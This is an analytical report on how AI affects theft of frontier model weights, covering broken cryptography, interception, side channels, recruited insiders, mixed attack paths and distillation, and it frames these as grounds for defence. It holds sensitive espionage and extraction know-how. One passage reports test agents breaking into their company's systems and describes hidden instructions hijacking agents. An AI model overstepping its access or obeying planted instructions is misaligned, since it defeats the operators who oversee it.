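Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office disclosed a separate and more immediate problem in a joint statement. They said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own press release, the NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

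British officials confirmed that this discovery was unrelated to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, as saying the discovery is new and valid. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

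On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them and companies have to replace the affected methods. They do not affect the post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), which is responsible for those standards, had already said it remained confident in them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to cover only the published lattice research, but the companies' statement addresses the newly found weaknesses.

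Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA tells operators to look for several algorithms, including the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web. He concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the NSA already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so it might have published the same list even if there were no new attack.

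Hurst's objection is a good one as far as the list is concerned. But Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says a reliable source told him that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken if it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can yet read a real message. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but an AI developer loses little by assuming Valsorda is right, since it has to replace these curves anyway.

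Two companies made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a state with a comparable model could make them too. That probably matters more for weight theft than which algorithm was involved. The companies are withholding their methods and strengthening safeguards against this use of their models, and Schneier expects restrictions on research to help only for some months, until open models catch up. Stealing an unreleased model might be a quicker way to get the same results, so these discoveries also give attackers more reason to steal weights. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

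Some states may also have already known about the weaknesses. Soghoian raises this possibility about the NSA, though there is no public evidence for it. If they had, AI would have given them nothing new and mainly helped their rivals catch up.

### Recording traffic now and decrypting it later

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic and wait for a way to read it. The NSA said in a press release that adversaries are already doing this. Replacing the encryption protects only what a company sends afterwards, because the company can't take back the copies an eavesdropper already has.

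Storing all intercepted traffic is expensive, because a single link that carries 100 gigabits a second fills about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of storage a day. But an observer can often choose what to record, since encryption usually hides only the contents of messages and not how much data passed between two sites or when. A transfer of several terabytes between two AI data centres is likely to stand out, and anyone who records only that transfer can keep it on a pocket-sized drive.

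Each connection normally uses a new key, so an eavesdropper who needs a lot of computing to recover each key will attack only the most valuable recordings. A company can increase the computing needed by changing keys often. If it agrees on a fresh key for every gigabyte, the eavesdropper has to recover 2,000 keys to read a two-terabyte file. This doesn't help much if most of the computing for one key can be reused for the others. In 2015 researchers described such a case, called Logjam, in which many systems shared the same prime numbers, so a state could have done the hardest part of the work once for all of them.

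Waiting is a poor strategy for a weight thief because weights lose value quickly. On AISI's figures, open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, and once anyone can download an equally good model, there is little reason to decrypt an old one. If the value of a set of weights halves every *h* years, the fraction left after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

If weights lose half their value every six months (a rough guess from AISI's figures), a thief who waits ten years for a quantum computer gets about a millionth of the original value, while one who waits a year gets a quarter. A new attack that works on ordinary computers could shorten the wait from ten years towards one, so the December discoveries matter for weights even if nobody can exploit them widely yet. Valsorda warns that recorded connections without post-quantum protection may become readable much sooner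 than people expected.

Some recordings keep their value for longer. A developer may never release its most dangerous model, so an open equivalent might not appear on schedule. Messages between researchers can also reveal methods that a rival hasn't thought of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can convey some of these insights.

The official deadlines are slow compared with how quickly weights become outdated. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that American agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier. Whitehouse says that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has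 post-quantum protection. The NCSC warns in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, so companies should expect to change methods again.

Until it has replaced every system, a developer can encrypt the weights with a second key before sending them, and carry that key to the other site by hand. An eavesdropper who breaks the public-key method protecting the connection then still has only an encrypted file.

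### Making sense of the traffic

Agencies that tap cables have long collected more than they could read. The Guardian reported in 2013 that about 550 British and American analysts worked on the material from GCHQ's taps, and that the system could hold the content for only three days. An agency with those limits can listen to only a few of the people whose communications it collects.

AI can transcribe speech, translate it and search it for meaning, which removes much of this limit. Suppose that 500 employees of an AI company each spend half an hour a day on calls that a spy can hear. It would take more than 30 people working full-time to listen to those 250 hours of speech once. The transcripts come to about 3 million tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the price RAND gave in 2024, a model could read them all for about $15 a day, plus the cost of transcription.

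The model doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 10,000 conversations include five that would help a thief, and that the model catches four of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Analysts would miss one useful conversation, but they would have to check only about 104 conversations, or 1 percent of the total. Older software could search for words such as "password", but a language model can recognise that two engineers are complaining about a broken security check, even if they don't use those words.

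A thief could use such conversations to learn who has access to the weights, when the company plans to move them, and over which link. RAND also mentions passwords and material for extortion. This information could help the thief get to the weights, but the thief would still need another way to steal them.

AI can analyse only what the spy can read. Many work calls and messages are now encrypted, so bulk collection yields less unencrypted content than it once did. The best sources are probably ordinary phone calls, hidden microphones, infected phones and companies that a government can compel to hand over customer data.

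AI may most help countries that have useful territory but few trained analysts. A middle-sized state where several undersea cables come ashore could already record foreign traffic, but it might have had nobody to translate it. The strongest agencies already had thousands of linguists and mathematicians, but AI lets even them watch many more people, including the staff of small suppliers. A lone hacker can use the same AI but has no intercepted traffic for it to analyze.

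### Radio waves, power use and sound

A computer's power use varies with the calculation it is doing. Its circuits also give off faint radio waves, and some components make sounds. If any of these signals dep ​ends on secret data, somebody who measures it can work out part of the data. Such a leak is called a side channel. American officials knew about the problem by the Second World War, but according to RAND the first unclassified paper on it appeared in 1985.

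Side channels carry so little data that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights through them. Encryption keys and logins are better targets, as they are for a hardware Trojan. In one study that RAND cites, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered the weights of neural networks from radio emissions, but the networks were small and ran on simple chips.

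RAND highlighted its experts' disagreement on two subjects, one of which was side channels. They may disagree partly because most published work comes from laboratories, while intelligence services keep their successes secret. RAND also suspects that AI chips are more vulnerable than older hardware because the chips are relatively new.

AI is already useful for interpreting these signals. To attack a chip, researchers can train a neural network to recognise patterns in the power use of an identical chip working with known keys. In 2017 Cagli, Dumas and Prouff showed that such a network could work on chips designed to vary their timing to confuse an attacker. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) trained a network on the sound of typing. It identified 95 percent of keystrokes recorded by a nearby phone and 93 percent of those recorded over a Zoom call. They trained and tested it on the same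 laptop, so it would probably do worse on someone else's laptop. These networks are specialised, but a general AI agent could now write the software and run many such experiments, as agents did for the RSA records.

Better interpretation can also reduce how long the attacker has to stay near the machine. Random noise averages out over repeated measurements, but slowly. If the noise is ten times stronger, the attacker needs about 100 times as many measurements to get an equally clear signal, which is why RAND recommends adding noise at security level 5. If a better model needs only a tenth as many measurements, an attacker who would have had to record for ten hours still has to record for one.

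Getting close enough to record a machine's emissions usually takes a person or an agency with property in the right place. To listen to an Egyptian cipher machine, the CIA put microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. AI would still need somebody to install the equipment in such an office, and guards or shielded walls can keep a recorder out of range.

But an attacker may be able to use equipment that is already near the target. Malicious software can turn an employee's phone into the microphone. On a cloud service, an attacker may be able to rent space on the same physical machine as the target and measure how the shared parts behave. These attacks require software skills or a cloud account rather than a nearby building, and AI can do much of the work. A developer can largely prevent both by keeping its weights on machines it shares with nobody and banning phones near them.

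### How far territory still limits these routes

Who can copy an AI company's long-distance traffic still depends largely on territory and legal power. An amateur or a lone professional probably still scores 1 for eavesdropping, however good their AI is. The main way around this is to break into a telecom company or a phone, but that is a software attack and gives access to much less traffic than tapping a cable does.

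A state that already has the access was limited by a shortage of analysts and of ways through the encryption, rather than by territory. AI can do the analysts' work and can perhaps find ways through the encryption. If such a state has found weaknesses like those the American companies reported, its score for exploiting flaws in encryption may have risen from 3 to 4 against companies that still use the older methods. An OC4 attacker's score for side channels may have risen from 2 to 3. Both guesses rest on less evidence than those for software flaws, because the important results are secret.

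AI therefore widens the gap between weaker and stronger attackers on these routes, whereas with software flaws it mostly helps weaker attackers catch up. A developer that fears criminals can give interception a fairly low priority, but one that fears states should replace its older encryption before it next sends weights between sites, since it can't know who is recording the traffic.

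## Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

Encryption doesn't protect weights from people whose jobs include using them. An employee already has a badge, a login and a security key, so an outsider who gets an employee's help can skip much of the work of breaking in. The outsider may pay, persuade or threaten someone on the staff, or send somebody to apply for a job. AI can do much of the research and writing, but it can't make an unwilling person help. (Tricking staff who mean no harm is a form of phishing.)

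RAND scored five routes of this kind. The last column is an inference.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What the attacker mostly needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Money, or an employee with a grievance or a cause |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | A threat that the employee believes |
| Planted candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | A qualified person willing to spy, and time |
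| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Power over the whole company |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | A role that the company trusts, such as business partner |

In 2024, a criminal syndicate was as likely to succeed at bribery or extortion as a standard state operation. The syndicate scores 4 for likelihood of success, while a lone professional scores 1. RAND gives the professional a budget of $10,000, which a senior AI engineer may earn in a week or two, and the syndicate $1 million. The syndicate's category also includes disgruntled employees, who may not need a bribe. Bribery and extortion are therefore limited mainly by money and by how many people are willing.

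RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and deserve a lot of effort.

### How an outsider recruits an insider

Recruitment has roughly five steps.

| Step | Where AI saves labour | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting someone with access and a reason to help | Researching thousands of employees | Knowledge of debts, quarrels and doubts that people keep private |
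| Approaching them | Inventing an identity and keeping up a conversation | Someone to turn up if the target wants to meet |
| Giving them a motive | Fitting the story to the target's beliefs | Money, or a credible threat |
| Handling them afterwards | Answering questions and calming nerves at any hour | A relationship that survives the fear of prison |
| Extracting the material | Explaining technical steps | The insider's access and nerve |

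Finding potential recruits has become very cheap. Czybik and colleagues paid 3 cents per person to research someone and write a phishing email, and at that price an attacker could look into 5,000 employees for $150. The first approach has also become cheaper, because AI can do it when it happens online. According to RAND, recruiters often start with an attractive business or academic proposal, or with a romantic interest, and meet their targets at conferences, in bars or online.

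Recruiters can hide whom they work for. An engineer who would never help a foreign intelligence service might help someone who claims to be campaigning for more openness or to want slower AI progress. The engineer may not recognise a bribe if it is presented as a fee for trying out a new product. If the engineer reports the approach, the company learns only about a false identity. AI can create a different false identity for each target, which is probably its largest contribution to recruitment.

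AI's labour savings matter less when the recruiter also has to pay a bribe. Suppose recruiting an engineer takes $100,000 of labour and a $900,000 bribe. Even if AI did all the labour for free, the total would fall by only 10 percent. A recruiter who finds somebody with a strong belief or grievance can save much more on the bribe. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America.

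A recruiter gains little by approaching more people if those people are likely to report it. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of agreeing and a 20 percent chance of alerting the security team, which then stops the operation. If the recruiter approaches people one after another, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is at most 2/(2 + 20), or about 9 percent, however long the list. If AI made the approaches subtle enough to cut the reporting rate to 5 percent, the limit would rise to 2/7, or about 29 percent. AI would therefore help the recruiter more by making approaches less suspicious than by making it easier to approach more people.

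Later steps often still require people to be there in person. The Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals whom it accused of trying to recruit members of the US military. The FBI's director said the scheme paid sources through dead drops, hidden places where one person leaves a package for another. Technology workers have been targets too. The Justice Department's case page *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. One of them received payments from a Saudi official. The employees were useful because they could look up the accounts, which took no unusual technical skill.

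### Threats against people and companies

Extortion doesn't always require a state's resources. RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. An attacker can also persuade an employee to break a small rule, then threaten to reveal it unless the employee does more. AI could handle the friendly conversation at the start, or fake an embarrassing recording to use as blackmail.

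The employee still has to believe the threat and fear it more than the consequences of helping. A company can weaken blackmail over a small mistake by promising that anyone who reports one early will keep their job. That promise does little to help an employee whose relatives live under the government making the threat. RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. AI can't give a criminal group a government's power over an employee's relatives.

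A state can also pressure the company itself, for example through its laws or an investor. Starting at security level 4, RAND recommends vetting investors and others with influence over the company. AI adds almost nothing to this route. It could make a front company a more convincing business partner, but a developer would presumably investigate any partner before giving it access to the weights.

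### Planted candidates

Some states train agents to become strong job candidates. This is slow and expensive, but it can give the state a more reliable insider than a bribe would. Many employers look for similar qualifications, so a state may already have a suitable agent when it chooses a target. AI could tutor the candidate, but the state still has to find somebody talented who will live a double life for years.

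A cheaper method is to apply for a job under a false identity. AI can write the application, coach the applicant and alter the applicant's face on video calls. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Meeting every new employee in person would stop many of these applicants. A syndicate's score for planted candidates has perhaps risen from 1 to 2.

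### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

In a criminal case from October 2026, an insider allegedly used AI. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say he had no authority to enter meetings in that room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and the company's dealings with governments.

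The complaint describes two uses of AI. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent about meeting rooms, including where the company met external partners, about six weeks before the recorder appeared. Investigators also found requests for help building a recorder and encrypting its memory card, sent from a chatbot account linked to his wife. The complaint does not charge her. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded anything.

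These are allegations. Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and the trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

The suspicion of espionage has weakened since the arrest. In October the judge ordered Alfozan held until trial because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for a job on an AI project there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. But on 24 November the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

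The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't necessarily over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The messages about a job also show a difficulty for security teams, because a foreign government may start with the same conversation whether it wants to hire an engineer or recruit a spy.

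The alleged target was conversation, which an insider can steal much more easily than weights. A thumb-sized recorder can capture an idea for a better training method, but it can't copy a file of several terabytes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human intelligence threats to research insights as highly feasible for every class of attacker. For weights, RAND gave amateurs and lone professionals the lowest score on all five routes.

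### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The convictions were for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

 The jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

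The judge later threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld the others. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

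Ding's case suggests that an insider with enough access doesn't need to be well organised or use AI. But he took 2,000 pages of documents, which come to only 6 megabytes at about 3 kilobytes of text per page. Two terabytes of weights are more than 300,000 times as much data and would have been much harder to get out.

### When AI supplies the missing skill

The best reason to think AI makes insiders more dangerous is that many people with access to the weights lack the skill to steal them. At a laboratory that follows RAND's advice for security level 3, even authorised staff reach the weights through software that makes copying hard. An insider may need to find a flaw in that software, which most employees couldn't do alone but a capable model might.

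Suppose 1,000 people have some access to systems that lead to the weights, one in 500 would steal them for the right offer, and one in ten of those people has the skill to do it. The chance that at least one person is both willing and able is about 18 percent. If AI gives everyone the skill, the chance rises to about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, and a good model can't remove every technical obstacle. But the example shows how much a company may be relying on its employees' lack of skill.

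AI could also make bribery cheaper by giving attackers more people to bribe. An attacker who once needed a senior engineer might now need only a contractor or an administrator with emergency access, who may accept less money. A lone professional's score for bribery may therefore have risen from 1 to 2, even though AI doesn't supply the bribe. A syndicate's score has probably stayed at 4, because it could already afford to look for someone skilled.

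The OpenAI case is only weak evidence for this argument. If the allegations are true, an insider used AI for technical help, but an engineer at an AI company could probably have built a recorder without it. The chatbot also left records that investigators used. A more careful insider could run an open-weight model at home and leave no such records with an AI company.

Some defences, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, work however much the insider knows.

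### AI agents with staff credentials

AI companies increasingly give AI agents access to internal documents, calendars and code. These agents can leak information or misuse their permissions much as employees can. An attacker can steal an agent's login, tamper with its software, or hide instructions in something it reads, instead of having to bribe or threaten it. All three methods mainly require skilled labour, so AI helps with them far more than with recruiting a person.

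An employee can also use an agent to get information. In the OpenAI case, the productivity agent allegedly answered questions about where executives met. If an agent has access to more information than the person asking, that person may learn things the company never meant to share. The simplest precaution is to give an agent no more access than the person it is working for, and to have it refuse or report unusual requests.

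Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker, as OpenAI's test agents did when they got into the company's own systems. A company can at least record everything an agent does, test it thousands of times before giving it access, and withdraw its permissions in seconds, which it can't do with an employee.

But copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Suppose a request for the weights needs two approvals, and each approver has a 1 percent chance of falling for a trick. If the approvers are independent, both fall for it 0.01 percent of the time. If they are two copies of the same model reading the same request, the figure may be close to 1 percent. At least one approver should therefore be a person.

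The laboratories' published security measures still deal mostly with human staff. The draft *SL5 Standard*'s rules on outside data and signed programs cover part of the problem with agents, but well-hidden instructions could still get past the screening. Agents therefore turn part of the insider problem into an unsolved software problem.

### Fewer people, and two at a time

The most direct defence against insiders is to give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better software could narrow the disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to read its weights.

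Requiring two people to approve anything sensitive helps much more when few people have access. The table uses the earlier assumptions that one person in 500 is willing to steal and that AI gives every such person the skill.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 30 | 6% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 people, there is still a good chance that two of them are willing, although they would have to find each other or work for the same attacker. With 30, two willing people are very unlikely. The rule fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, as busy colleagues who trust each other may well do. It also fails if one administrator can switch it off.

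Physical supervision follows the same principle. At security level 5, RAND recommends supervised access for everyone, with rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. From level 3, it recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices where the weights are kept. The OpenAI case is a reason to search meeting rooms too. The conference room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, and the company added one only after staff found the recorder.

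### Vetting and watching staff

Vetting can catch false identities, hidden debts and undisclosed ties to a government, but it can't predict every change of loyalty. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI calls the most damaging spy in its history, was one of its own agents. So companies also need to notice changes after hiring. RAND recommends an insider-threat programme from security level 3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity from level 4.

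AI companies have begun to hire people who know how spies recruit. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. According to Constantin, OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Anthropic says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

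These measures should make recruitment harder, but outsiders cannot easily measure their effect because companies rarely announce that they have caught a spy. The measures also have drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest levels of protection for research insights to involve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some researchers would refuse to work under such rules, and others might come to resent their employer. Resentment is one of the motives recruiters look for. Protecting weights can be less intrusive, because a company can limit its strictest controls to the few people and machines that handle the file.

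## How routes combine and replace one another

A thief needs only one complete route to the weights and will usually take the easiest. AI can therefore make theft much easier by helping with a single route, even if it barely affects the others. A company that blocks that route may only divert the attacker to the next easiest one.

### The cheapest complete path

A path is a series of steps that takes the attacker all the way from outside the company to a usable copy of the weights. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of the steps on a path, then

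cost of theft = the minimum, over all paths, of (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

These costs have to include failures. If an attempt costs $200,000 and works one time in ten, each success costs $2 million on average.

Suppose an attacker has the three paths in the table. The starting costs and labour shares are invented, and the other figures follow from the labour-share formula.

| Path | Labour share | Cost without AI | Labour ten times cheaper | Remote path then made ten times more expensive |
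|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | 90% | $2 million | $0.38 million | $3.8 million |
| Insider | 20% | $1.5 million | $1.23 million | $1.23 million |
| Physical | 10% | $8 million | $7.28 million | $7.28 million |
| Cheapest | | Insider | Remote | Insider |

Without AI, the attacker would recruit an insider. If AI makes labour 1.5 times cheaper, remote intrusion and recruiting an insider both cost $1.4 million, and with any further drop the attacker would switch to remote intrusion. Once labour is ten times cheaper, remote intrusion costs about a third as much as the insider.

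If the company then makes remote intrusion ten times more expensive, the attacker goes back to the insider, and the cost of theft rises by a factor of about 3.2, from $0.38 million to $1.23 million. Making remote intrusion even harder doesn't raise that cost further unless the company also makes its staff harder to recruit.

A criminal syndicate with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes couldn't afford any of these paths without AI. AI lowers labour costs enough to bring remote intrusion within that budget, but the company's response then raises the cost above it again.

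The difficulty of each route also depends on the attacker. An employee who already has access to the weights can use the insider route with almost no effort, and a government with legal power over a data centre can get physical access much more easily than a criminal can. Attackers also don't know how difficult every route is, and may prefer methods they have used before. Comparing the difficulty of routes is therefore better for predicting where attacks will move over several years than for predicting what one attacker will do next.

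Some evidence suggests that remote intrusion now takes few resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that anyone can download software, such as PentAGI, that automates each step of an attack. But breaking into a company is only part of stealing its weights, and the steps closest to the weights may take the most resources.

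The attacker can also choose where to steal the weights, since developers often run their models on other companies' machines. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. If theft would cost $5 million at one provider and $900,000 at another, the attacker would choose the second. The essay concludes that Anthropic's safety policy requires it to stop corporate spies at the companies that host its weights, and that it probably can't. People dispute whether the policy covers that threat, but the general argument is sound for any provider whose staff or systems could expose the weights.

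### Mixed operations

Attackers can also combine steps from different paths. Suppose $1.2 million of the remote path's original $2 million pays for work inside the network, and the other $800,000 pays for getting in. Instead of breaking in, the attacker could pay a junior contractor to plug in a device. Recruiting the contractor would cost $400,000, of which 20 percent is labour.

Without AI, this mixed path costs $1.6 million, slightly more than an insider who can do everything. With labour ten times cheaper, it costs $556,000, of which $328,000 goes to recruiting the contractor and $228,000 to the work inside the network. If the company has hardened only the systems that face the internet, this is now the cheapest path. The hardening then raises the cost of theft from $380,000 to $556,000, not to $1.23 million, and the syndicate can afford it after all.

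In this example, AI barely changed the price of the contractor's help but made that help worth buying. AI can therefore affect how many people are offered bribes even if it doesn't change the price. The same applies to planting devices and to carrying data out of an isolated building. These steps may become more common if AI makes the rest of the operation cheap, or less common if it makes a fully remote theft so cheap that nobody needs an accomplice.

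Hacking can also help a recruiter decide whom to approach. In the earlier example, the recruiter succeeded at most 9 percent of the time, because 2 percent of people would agree and 20 percent would report the approach. Suppose an intruder reads private messages and finds employees with serious debts, 20 percent of whom would agree. If 20 percent would still report the approach, the limit rises to 20/(20 + 20), or 50 percent.

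A recent incident at Anthropic combined a trusted position with a software flaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They could then use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of an outsider's tip in April 2026. This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported that month. The contractors didn't get any weights, but they got more access than either their jobs or the flaw alone would have given them.

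Mixed operations carry their own risks for the attacker. An accomplice can panic, talk or turn out to be working for the police, and a failure in one part can expose the rest. Requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights increases these risks, because the attacker then needs a second accomplice.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone with an account can query a model and use its answers to make a copy, so an attacker may not have to enter the company. Model extraction tries to recover the weights, while distillation trains another model to behave the same way.

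Extraction is easy for a very simple model. If a model multiplies two inputs by separate unknown weights and adds the results, two well-chosen queries reveal both weights. Extraction is harder for a large language model, which has a vast number of weights in many layers and outputs only the result of the last one.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered most of the information in the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. Before choosing a word, a language model gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. In Ada, the last layer computed these tens of thousands of scores from a list of only 1,024 numbers. The researchers used the pattern this leaves in the scores to work out the length of the list and, up to a certain kind of scrambling, the layer itself. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Nobody has published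 a way to recover all the layers of a large model.

A thief also has to collect a minimum amount of text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token of an answer carries at most about 17 bits of information. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, so recovering all of them from text takes about a trillion tokens. At RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost about $5 million. A copy compressed 16-fold would need about 60 billion tokens. Real answers are fairly predictable, so each token carries less information, and the actual token counts and costs would be much higher. A service that reveals scores as well as words gives away more information per token.

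AI could raise RAND's low scores for extraction by finding better mathematics, but it can't get around the lower limit. A developer can also notice an account that requests billions of tokens.

Distillation is much easier because the copy doesn't need the same weights. The attacker collects a large number of questions and the original model's answers, then trains a second model, the student, on them. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

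loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ)

where *p*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the original answer, given the question and the answer so far. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to give the same answers. This is almost the same procedure that developers use to train a model on ordinary text, so it requires computing power and a reasonably good student but no break-in.

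RAND also scored distillation low in 2024, perhaps because a student model rarely learns everything its teacher can do. Events since then suggest that RAND underestimated how useful a partial copy can be. In September 2026, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. MeriTalk reports that, according to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

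According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. Mahmood's written testimony cites a February memo in which OpenAI had made a similar accusation to a US congressional committee. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

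The number of tokens shows that the companies were trying hard, but not how much their models improved. It also suggests that they copied abilities rather than weights, since a few billion tokens are far too few to recover two terabytes of weights.

Anthropic has tested how much a student model can learn from its models' answers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts, with and without its defences. The defences replace the model's reasoning with a summary and have a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the original model writes between uses of tools. They clearly reduced what the students learned about coding and hacking, so unprotected transcripts do teach these skills. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust"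 against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Better defences against distillation could make weight theft more attractive. As an invented example, suppose a rival company values a stolen model at $100 million and a distilled copy at $60 million. Theft would cost it $50 million, mostly through the risk of sanctions and prosecution, while distillation would cost $5 million. The company would gain more from distillation ($55 million) than from theft ($50 million). If new defences halved the value of the distilled copy, the gain from distillation would fall to $25 million and theft would become the better choice. Anthropic makes the same argument in its risk report, where it expects thieves to have more reason to take the weights as it checks customers more strictly and limits distillation.

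A developer should therefore strengthen the security of its weights before, or at the same time as, it closes these easier routes.

### When the secret is small enough to remember

A rival that learns how a developer trained its model may not need the model or its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained two years of insights would need only an eighth of the computing, cutting the cost of a $200 million training run to about $25 million. For a rival with plenty of chips, these insights may be more useful than a stolen model, which will soon be out of date.

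Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes to such insights. A cap on outgoing data gives almost no protection, because an engineer can remember the main idea and explain it over dinner. Employees may also reveal insights accidentally, for instance in a conference talk. The easiest route is therefore often a conversation, which was already easy before AI. Even if AI made hacking effortless, such an insight might be hardly any easier to obtain.

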